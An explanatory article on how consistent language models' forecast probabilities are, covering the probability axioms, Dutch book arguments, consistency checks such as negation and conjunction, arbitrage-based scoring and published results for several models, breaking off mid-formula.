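# How consistent are large language models' probabilities and answers?

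## What coherence requires of a model's probabilities

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. People have begun to use these models as forecasters, asking about an election or a share price and getting back a probability between 0 and 1. We usually have to wait for the event to find out whether that probability was any good, but we can see immediately if a model's probabilities for related events contradict each other.

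Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before 1 September 2026. It gave 35%. In a fresh conversation, they asked for the chance that China would not do so, and it gave 88%. Exactly one of the two had to happen, so the chances should add up to 100%. They add up to 123%, so the answers are inconsistent regardless of what China did.

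A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could have produced all of them. A distribution gives each possible outcome a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and an event's probability is the total weight of the outcomes in which it happens. Probabilities of 0.35 for a blockade and 0.88 for no blockade are incoherent because they sum to 1.23 instead of 1. A consistency check is a group of related questions together with the rule that their answers must satisfy.

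### The rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the three axioms behind the rules. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A logical truth has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most of the rules that experimenters check can be derived from these axioms in a line or two. Exactly one of X and "not X" must happen, so their probabilities sum to 1. If X cannot happen without Y, then Y is at least as probable as X, because Y may also happen without X.

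*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such rules for testing models. The table shows the most important ones, each with probabilities that violate it. "P(Y given X)" means the probability of Y, assuming X happens.

| Rule | Condition | Numbers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.35 and 0.88 |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(X′) if X and X′ are the same event in other words | 0.03 and 0.10 |
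| Implication | P(X) ≤ P(Y) if X cannot happen without Y | 0.90 for X, 0.80 for Y |
| Conjunction | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | 0.7 and 0.6, with 0.2 for both |
| Disjunction | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y) | 0.7 and 0.6, with 0.4 for both and 0.8 for either |
| Conditional probability | P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) | 0.5 for X, 0.5 for Y given X, 0.5 for both |
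| Total probability | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × P(not Y) | 0.8 given Y, 0.2 given not Y, 0.5 for Y, but 0.7 for X |

The numbers in the first three rows are real answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the paraphrase pair, which was about a conflict between India and Pakistan, the model gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" and 10% to a death toll reaching "four figures". In the implication pair, which was about Nvidia's share price, it gave 80% to a close below $150 on some day in 2026 and 90% to a close below $140.

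A consistency check is valid only if the questions have the logical relation it assumes, and everyday English makes that relation easy to get wrong. Filbry and colleagues treat two questions as paraphrases when one asks whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal voting and the other asks whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. But a court can suspend a rule for a while without striking it down. Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which they listed as a violation, although both numbers could well be right. Gemini's answers, 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down, are inconsistent because striking a rule down also blocks it. Another pair treats Elon Musk being "removed" as head of Tesla and his still holding the job on 1 January 2027 as opposites. If he resigned, neither would be true, so a careful forecaster's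 two probabilities could sum to less than 1.

### The Dutch book theorem

The classic argument for obeying the probability axioms is based on betting. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti, who gave "coherent" its technical sense, developed it in 1937. Take a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose that an agent who gives the event probability *q* regards *q* as the fair price, and so will buy the contract for *q* or less and sell it for *q* or more. The theorem is that if the agent's prices break the axioms, someone can construct a set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, that loses the agent money whatever happens. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a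 loss.

Filbry and colleagues give a very simple example. Exactly one of two events, A and B, must happen, and an agent gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.5. A bettor sells the agent a contract on each event that pays 1 if the event happens. The agent considers each price fair on its own, so it pays 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10 for the two. Only one contract pays out, so the agent gets 1 back and loses 0.10 whichever event happens. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both contracts from the agent for 0.90 and collected 1.

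To exploit the Nvidia answers, the bettor buys the $150 contract from the agent for 0.80 and sells the agent the $140 contract for 0.90, gaining 0.10. If the price never closes below $150, neither contract pays and the bettor keeps the 0.10. If it closes below $140, both contracts pay, the payouts cancel out, and the bettor again keeps the 0.10. If the lowest close falls between $140 and $150, only the bettor's contract pays, and the agent loses 1.10 instead of 0.10. Bets on two or three events can be worked out by hand. For dozens of linked events, a linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

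The theorem is more useful for diagnosing inconsistency than for predicting that an incoherent agent will lose money. Nobody is actually trading against a chatbot's answers, and an agent can always decline to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that a bettor who took the opposite side of every bet would give the incoherent agent a guaranteed win, which he calls a "Czech book". But the agent in the example still values the same certain payment of 1 at 1.10 when it comes as two contracts and at 1 when it comes as one, and both Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) accordingly uses betting profit to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are, not to estimate how much money anyone could make.

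The axioms are too strict in one respect. They require probability 1 for every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved, so a mathematician who assigns 50% probability to an open conjecture is, strictly speaking, exposed to a Dutch book. This matters little when checking forecasts, because the wording usually makes clear how the questions are related.

### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

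Coherence is a weak standard, since even absurd probabilities can meet it. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster is perfectly coherent, because every answer follows from assigning all the probability to that one outcome.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for events that occurred and 0 for those that did not. Lower is better. Incoherent forecasts can score quite well. If no blockade of Taiwan occurred, Gemini's 35% and 88% would score (0.35² + 0.12²) / 2, or about 0.07. A coherent forecaster who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25, and one who was certain of a blockade would score 1, the worst possible.

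Calibration is separate from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Filbry and colleagues call it "an external and orthogonal criterion", external because it needs outcomes. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything can be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. On any list that contains each question along with its negation, exactly half of the statements come true, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated there without knowing anything. The forecaster also passes the complement check (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) and the paraphrase, implication and total probability checks. Of these checks, the forecaster fails only the conditional rule, which requires the probability of both events together to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5. A race between three candidates would also reveal the incoherence, because giving each a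 50% chance of winning adds up to 150%. Good results on negations and rewordings are therefore weak evidence of coherence, at least for a model that tends to give probabilities near 50%.

### Getting a probability out of a model

Any check of coherence needs probabilities from the model. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining them, including the prompt, the format and how many questions are asked at once. Several procedures are in use.

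The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Filbry and colleagues prompted the model to act as an expert predictor and reply to the question with exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1. A second way is to read the model's token probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate token. An experimenter can require a yes-or-no answer and read off the probability of the token "Yes". Experimenters commonly rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1. This makes the complement rule hold automatically between the two tokens, so a real test needs a separately worded negation. The third way is to run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. When the whole answer is a single token and the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities,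 the frequency of an answer estimates its token probability. When the model first writes out some reasoning, the frequency can differ from the token probability, since each run may reach a different conclusion.

The stated number can be far from both. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) described random processes to a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and asked it to draw from them. The model could correctly name the process and its settings for five of six common families of distributions. But when told to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, it put probability 0.678 on the token for heads. Larger models did not sample any better.

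Larger commercial models have a similar problem. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, prompted GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten times each to flip a coin, specifying a fair coin in five of the prompts. Both models answered heads every time, with a token probability of at least 0.998. That figure is a good measure of how likely the model was to write "heads", but it is far too high as the probability that the coin lands heads. The same confusion can arise with forecasts. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and can only answer yes or no does best to answer yes every time, so a probability near 1 on the token "Yes" is compatible with a forecast of 70%.

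For factual questions, token probabilities also vary widely with the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different lead-ins. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change of lead-in reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. That may help explain why earlier comparisons disagree. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated, while Ni and colleagues (2024) favoured token probabilities for less common questions. The two measures also seem to track rather different things. In *How do LLMs Compute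 Verbal Confidence* (2026), the log-probabilities of the answer tokens accounted for only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence.

So a finding of incoherence depends on how the probabilities were obtained as well as on the model. If a model's stated probabilities break a rule, its token probabilities may not, and vice versa. Andrews and Sarkar measure coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything worth calling a belief. Whether the stated probabilities guide what a model does is a separate question.

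### Separate and joint elicitation

The two Taiwan forecasts came from separate elicitation, in which each question is asked in its own conversation and the model has no access to the other questions or its earlier answers. In joint elicitation, related questions share one conversation. For example, Filbry and colleagues asked their questions one at a time and left the earlier questions and answers in view, while Andrews and Sarkar, in one variant of their experiment, listed all the events in a single message and asked for all the probabilities together.

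Asking questions separately is a harder test than asking them together, because the answers must fit a single distribution even though the model gives each one without the others in context. In a joint session, a model that has just written 0.35 for a blockade of Taiwan can get the probability of no blockade by subtracting from 1, so passing may reflect arithmetic as much as a settled view about Taiwan. Andrews and Sarkar used separate questions as their baseline because in real use, different people often ask related questions in unrelated sessions. Paleka and colleagues also asked each question separately.

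Asking the questions in separate conversations adds noise, because the software usually draws tokens at random. The same question can get different numbers on different runs, so some of the disagreement between conversations will be chance. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard the model. An excess of 23 percentage points is harder to dismiss, but one pair of answers can't show how much of it would remain if the experimenters asked each question twenty times and averaged the results.

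## Negation, conjunction and conditional checks on forecasts

To measure how often a model contradicts itself, researchers write hundreds of groups of related questions and check the model's answers to every group of a given type against the same rule.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested the consistency of language models' forecasts in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They wanted a way to catch mistakes in answers that people can't grade, for example because nobody knows the truth yet. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one-sentence questions about the future and applied four checks to the answers. The first two were the complement rule, usually called the negation check, and the paraphrase rule. The third compared forecasts of the same quantity at successive dates. For example, a sprinting world record can only get faster, so the time forecast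 for 2030 should not be slower than the time forecast for 2028. The fourth used Bayes' rule, under which P(X given Y) × P(Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X), because both products equal the probability that X and Y both happen.

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 on negations, paraphrases and successive dates, but it did no better on Bayes' rule. That check is more demanding because a model must give four probabilities, two of them conditional, that satisfy P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A). Fluri and his co-authors scored each check with its own formula, so errors on Bayes' rule and negation can't be compared on a common scale.

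### Building the questions

Paleka and colleagues, including two of the earlier paper's three authors, built a larger set of checks in 2024. They began with ordinary forecasting questions, each with a title, a date and a paragraph of criteria for deciding the answer. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites, and had language models write another 2,621 from news articles. All the events came after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the outcomes from it.

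News articles mostly describe things that happened, so questions written from them tend to have the answer yes. To offset this, the researchers had a model swap the main subjects in the questions for similar ones. For example, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to others about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan and wheat and hazelnuts in Turkey. A search-based model then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' own tests.

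OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these base questions into groups of related questions. A negation check needs one base question and its opposite, while a conjunction check needs two base questions and a third that joins them. One of the joined questions was whether, before 2028, the United States would pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and Canada would adopt a national AI policy. Random pairings would combine unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest by 2040. A model therefore scored 2,000 candidate combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones.

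Another model call then rejected groups whose questions did not have the intended logical relation, for instance if the criteria for "not X" were not the opposite of the criteria for X. The title and criteria of a single question can also conflict. In one of the paper's example base questions, the title gives the deadline for SpaceX to land people on Mars as "before 2030", but the criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030. A model could go by the title on this question and by the criteria on its negation, and its two probabilities would then not sum to 1 even if both were sensible.

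Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. The two o1 models are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers tested most of the other models twice, once asking for only a number and once prompting the model to reason first. For each of ten checks, each forecaster received 500 groups of questions, 200 from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. The exception was o1-preview, which the researchers limited to 50 groups per check because of its cost.

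| Check | Questions asked | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | X; not X | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | X; X′ (X in other words) | P(X) = P(X′) |
| Consequence | X; Y, where X implies Y | P(X) ≤ P(Y) |
| And | X; Y; X and Y | max(P(X) + P(Y) − 1, 0) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y)) |
| Or | X; Y; X or Y | max(P(X), P(Y)) ≤ P(X or Y) ≤ min(1, P(X) + P(Y)) |
| AndOr | X; Y; X and Y; X or Y | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) |
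| But | X; Y but not X; X or Y | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y but not X) |
| Cond | X; Y given X; X and Y | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) |
| CondCond | X; Y given X; Z given X and Y; all three | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) |
| ExpEvidence | X; Y; X given Y; X given not Y | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × (1 − P(Y)) |

### Scoring by guaranteed profit

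Each set of answers needs a consistency score. Betting profit at fixed prices doesn't work as that score, because a bettor could repeat a winning set of bets without limit and so make unlimited profit from any inconsistency, however small.

Paleka and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that changes its price in response to each trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ gains ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a bettor who moves a price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains about 0.18 if the event happens and loses about 0.22 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is the largest amount a bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the questions in the group.

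For negation, the answer has a simple formula. Suppose that the model gives X probability *a* and "not X" probability *b*, and the bettor moves these prices to *p* and 1 − *p*. If X happens, the bettor's profit is 2 ln *p* − ln *a* − ln(1 − *b*). If X doesn't happen, it is 2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) − ln *b*. Raising *p* increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed amount is highest when the two are equal. Solving for that point gives a profit of

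V = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

The bettor's profit, V, is zero if the two forecasts sum to 1 and about 0.01 if they are 0.5 and 0.6. In the second case, the bettor sets the price of X at about 0.45, between the 0.50 that the model gave X directly and the 0.40 implied by its 0.60 for the opposite. The researchers counted any group with a profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. They compared an inconsistency of this size to giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. Gemini's forecasts of 0.35 and 0.88 for Taiwan give a profit of 0.079, about eight times the threshold.

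The formula penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for X and 0.01 for not-X also miss a total of 1 by ten percentage points, but they give a profit of about 0.057, nearly six times as much as 0.5 and 0.6. The heavier penalty makes sense because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that X won't happen and the second a 1% chance, and for many decisions that difference matters much more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

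For a paraphrase, *b* is a second forecast of X itself, so *b* and 1 − *b* change places in the formula. Gemini's 3% and 10% for the two versions of the India–Pakistan question give 0.022 and fail. The conditional check works in nearly the same way. If the model gives *a* to X, *b* to Y given X and *c* to both, the profit is

V = −2 ln( √(*abc*) + √((1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*)) )

This is the paraphrase formula. It treats *ab*, the product of the first two answers, and *c*, the direct answer about both events, as two forecasts of the same thing. Answers of 0.5 to all three questions score 0.069 and clearly fail the check. For most of the other checks, the algebra is unwieldy, so the researchers compute the profit numerically.

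### Scoring by sampling error

Their other measure, which they call frequentist, compares each inconsistency with the amount of random error that a good forecaster might make. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it *n* times and reports the fraction of runs in which an event occurs. The reported number will vary around the true probability *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Two such estimates for an event and its opposite won't sum to exactly 1, but they should come close. The score for negation is

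v = |*a* + *b* − 1| / √( *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the model is certain. The researchers set *n* at 400 and allowed an error of 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a threshold of about 0.129. The pair of forecasts 0.5 and 0.59 just passes, while the pair 0.5 and 0.6 just fails, so the two measures agree closely on simple cases. They can differ on checks that involve three or four forecasts.

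The figure of 400 runs is a choice about how strict to be. The researchers left it to future work to estimate how much each model's answers vary. So neither measure can separate a model that gives stable but contradictory answers from one whose answers change from query to query, since both would fail often.

### What o1-mini got wrong

Paleka and colleagues published the full results for o1-mini as evidence that even good reasoning models are inconsistent. The left half of the table below shows the share of groups o1-mini failed by the profit measure. The right half shows correlations between profit and the Brier score across forecasters, which the next part explains.

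| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
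| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks but only about a quarter of the conjunction checks, whose violation in people psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model understands "and" better than "not". The negation rule is an equation, so once the model has given one probability, the other has to land close to a single value. The conjunction rule only sets limits, and any number between them passes.

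With the 0.01 threshold, a forecaster who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would fail about 84% of negation checks but only about 42% of consequence checks, because half of the random pairs would happen to be in the right order. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 27% of consequence checks. These results are much closer than they look, since each is roughly two thirds of the random forecaster's failure rate.

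The form of the rule does not fully explain the failure rates, though. The Or check is also an inequality, yet o1-mini failed it about twice as often as the And check. Given the same two probabilities, the range of passing answers is equally wide for both checks. If P(X) is 0.3 and P(Y) is 0.4, for example, P(X and Y) can be anything from 0 to 0.3, and P(X or Y) anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Either the model found "or" harder to judge, or GPT-4o wrote worse questions for that check.

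Passing And is also weak evidence that the model's probability for both events fits with its other answers. A model that gives 0.7 to X and 0.6 to Y fails if it gives 0.1 to both happening, but passes with either 0.35 or 0.55. For Cond, the model also gives the probability of Y given X, which leaves only one consistent value for the probability of both. On the news questions, o1-mini failed 66% of the Cond checks, almost three times its failure rate on And.

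The frequentist measure gives similar results for negation, with 61% and 56% failures, but higher failure rates on some of the longer checks. By this measure, o1-mini fails the But check 79% and 80% of the time, compared with 60% and 63% by profit. Failure rates therefore depend quite a lot on the measure and threshold, and a claim that a model is "inconsistent half the time" means little unless it specifies both.

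### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

The questions had known answers, so Paleka and colleagues could test whether more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. For each check, they correlated the forecasters' average violation with their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On questions from the forecasting sites, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On the news questions, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so forecasters with fewer violations were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

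These correlations rest on at most fourteen forecasters. The researchers list fifteen, several of which are the same model with a different prompt, but they excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. With fourteen independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The −0.36 is therefore better read as showing no clear relationship than as evidence that coherence harms accuracy, while the 0.92 is hard to attribute to chance.

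But, Cond and CondCond may be much more informative than the other checks because cautious answers can't satisfy them. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question fails these three and passes the other seven. By the profit measure, the three also have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A model that stays close to 50% because it has little relevant information can look coherent on the other seven, which weakens their link to accuracy. ExpEvidence fits this pattern. It involves conditional probabilities, as Cond does, but constant answers of 50% pass it, and its correlations are only 0.20 and −0.11. This explanation comes after the fact, however, and the And check doesn't fit it well, since 50% answers pass that check and its correlations are still 0.68 and 0.54.

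The researchers caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they looked at errors on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. Those errors correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations were only slightly higher for average profit across all ten checks, at 0.62 and 0.49, although they reached 0.85 and 0.66 for the frequentist measure. The Brier scores also depend partly on when each model's training data ended, since a model with more recent data has an advantage on events in the summer of 2024.

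These results don't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit particular rules, using a method they call ArbitrageForecaster, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. They also warn that a model trained to reduce its violations could do so without getting better at forecasting.

### The 2028 questions and a later model

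These results are all for models from 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks, based on 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028, so that others could test newer models on them. As a baseline, they ran GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering. By the profit measure, it failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and 7% of the consequence checks.

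*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on this set for two newer models. Qwen3-8B is an open reasoning model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. OpenForecaster-8B is Qwen3-8B trained further on about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus, with rewards for accurate answers and well-judged confidence. The table gives the average guaranteed profit, so lower is better.

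| Check | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | OpenForecaster-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Consequence | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Or | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| AndOr | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| But | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Cond | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| CondCond | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
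| All checks | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Different teams ran GPT-4o and the two 8-billion-parameter models, so small differences between the GPT-4o column and the others mean little. Overall, Qwen3-8B is about as incoherent as GPT-4o. The comparison between Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster-8B is more informative because the same team tested both. Training a model to forecast better reduced its average violation by 15%, even though consistency was not part of the reward, but by only 4% on the frequentist measure.

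The improvement was uneven. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75%, while violations of the negation rule, the simplest of the ten checks, rose by 46%. A good average across all ten can hide a serious weakness like this. The training data may be part of the reason for the increase. Nearly all of the questions were open-ended, so the model had to name an answer, such as a person or a country, and say how likely it was to be right. It got very little practice in estimating the chance that something would not happen.

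### Results from 2026

More recent models have been tested with different questions and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable with o1-mini's failure rates. They do very well on the conjunction rule in *OptimismBench*, a 2026 test of forecasting bias that includes 50 English items checking whether a model gives two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. It reports no violations for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. These items check only the upper limit that the And rule sets on the combined probability, and a model can stay under it just by giving low probabilities to combined events.

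Language models still have trouble with rules that require probabilities to add up to an exact total. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search. They started with 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related question: the opposite of the event, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%.

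A model acting as judge rejected 35 of the 404 lists of alternatives and far smaller shares of the other two types. The researchers then read 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes, so they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the approved groups of each type were faulty. Bad questions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results that follow.

For pairs of opposites, the mean squared error was 0.047. Its square root means that the two forecasts' sum typically missed 1 by about 22 percentage points, almost as much as in the Taiwan pair. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so many pairs were probably much closer. For the lists of alternatives, the root-mean-square error was about 47 points, partly because errors can add up across three or more forecasts. For nested events, where the rule is an inequality, the average violation was less than 2 points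 per step, but this is a plain average that counts every correct ordering as zero.

A system with a search tool can also give inconsistent forecasts because it runs a new search for each question. It may base its forecast of an event on one set of articles and its forecast of the opposite on another. Yuan and colleagues also pooled ten independent runs for each question, which shows how much of the inconsistency is random. Pooling reduced violations on opposites and lists of alternatives by 42%. If pooling means simple averaging, it should remove about nine tenths of any purely random squared error, so more than half of the original violation seems to be persistent incoherence.

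How experimenters get the probability matters here too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a more recent open model, on a set of linked questions. Its violation of the negation rule was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the experimenters read them from its first token. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence on the law of total probability, a more general form of the ExpEvidence rule, varied about 4.5-fold across seven leading models.

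FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks such as negation and implication. It gives no failure rates or thresholds, so this claim is weaker evidence than the measured errors of GPT-5.1. Both findings could still be right, because FutureSearch's agents use later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and spend several minutes researching each question.

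FutureSearch argues that the more interesting contradictions break no law of probability. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any of those countries, the chance that it invades Austria is about 88%, which is implausibly high. The company has a model review related forecasts for such problems and revise them, then measures how much the probabilities change. The average change per question ranged from 0.96 percentage points for an agent using Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one using Claude Sonnet 5. Across nine agents on 1,430 questions, the ranking by this measure agreed closely with the ranking by accuracy (rank correlation 0.85).

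That is a stronger relationship than most of the 2024 checks had with accuracy, but this check also depends on the reviewing model's knowledge of the world. To decide that Austria is an unlikely target, the reviewer needs to know about Russia and Austria as well as about probability. An agent can therefore score badly because the reviewer disagrees with it about the world, and if the reviewer is a good forecaster, that disagreement will predict errors. The revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them statistically significantly, which suggests that the reviewer contributed some forecasting skill of its own.

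## Guaranteed betting profit across a whole set of events

A set of forecasts can pass every check on pairs of questions and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "X and Y", 0.5 to "X but not Y" and 0.8 to X. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but the three together are not, because the first two imply that X has a probability of 1. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, use a variant of this case to show that looking for the smallest group of contradictory forecasts can be misleading. If the forecaster raises "X and Y" to 0.51, the smallest such group is "X and Y" and "X but not Y". Their sum, 1.01, exceeds 1 by only 0.01, but it exceeds the 0.8 given to X by 0.21.

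Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by using a linear program to find the most profitable set of bets against all the answers at once.

### Setting up the bets

The procedure starts by dividing the future into atoms, the most specific outcomes the questions distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar's questions are about a share's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. They split the possible values at −1, 0 and 1 into four bins, each of which is an atom. Every question asks whether the return will fall in a particular bin or combination of bins.

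An incidence matrix has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the event happens in that atom and a 0 where it doesn't. The table shows three rows of the matrix for one share, along with the probabilities the model gave and the bets that exploit them.

| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or above | Stated probability | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 |
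| Return from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a contract on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the purchased contracts pays a third, which covers the third the bettor owes on the one sold. If it lands anywhere else, no contract pays, so the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

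With unlimited stakes, the bettor could make that profit as large as they liked. Paleka and colleagues prevented this by making prices move against the bettor. Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and cap the total stake at one contract, counting both purchases and sales, so each stake in the example is a third. Dividing a sure loss by the size of the bets is an older idea. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compared several ways of measuring that size, from the gambler's side, the bookmaker's side and a neutral position.

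In symbols, let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, *b*ᵢ the stake on it (negative for a sale) and *M*ᵢⱼ the matrix entry for event *i* and atom *j*. The arbitrage profit is

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

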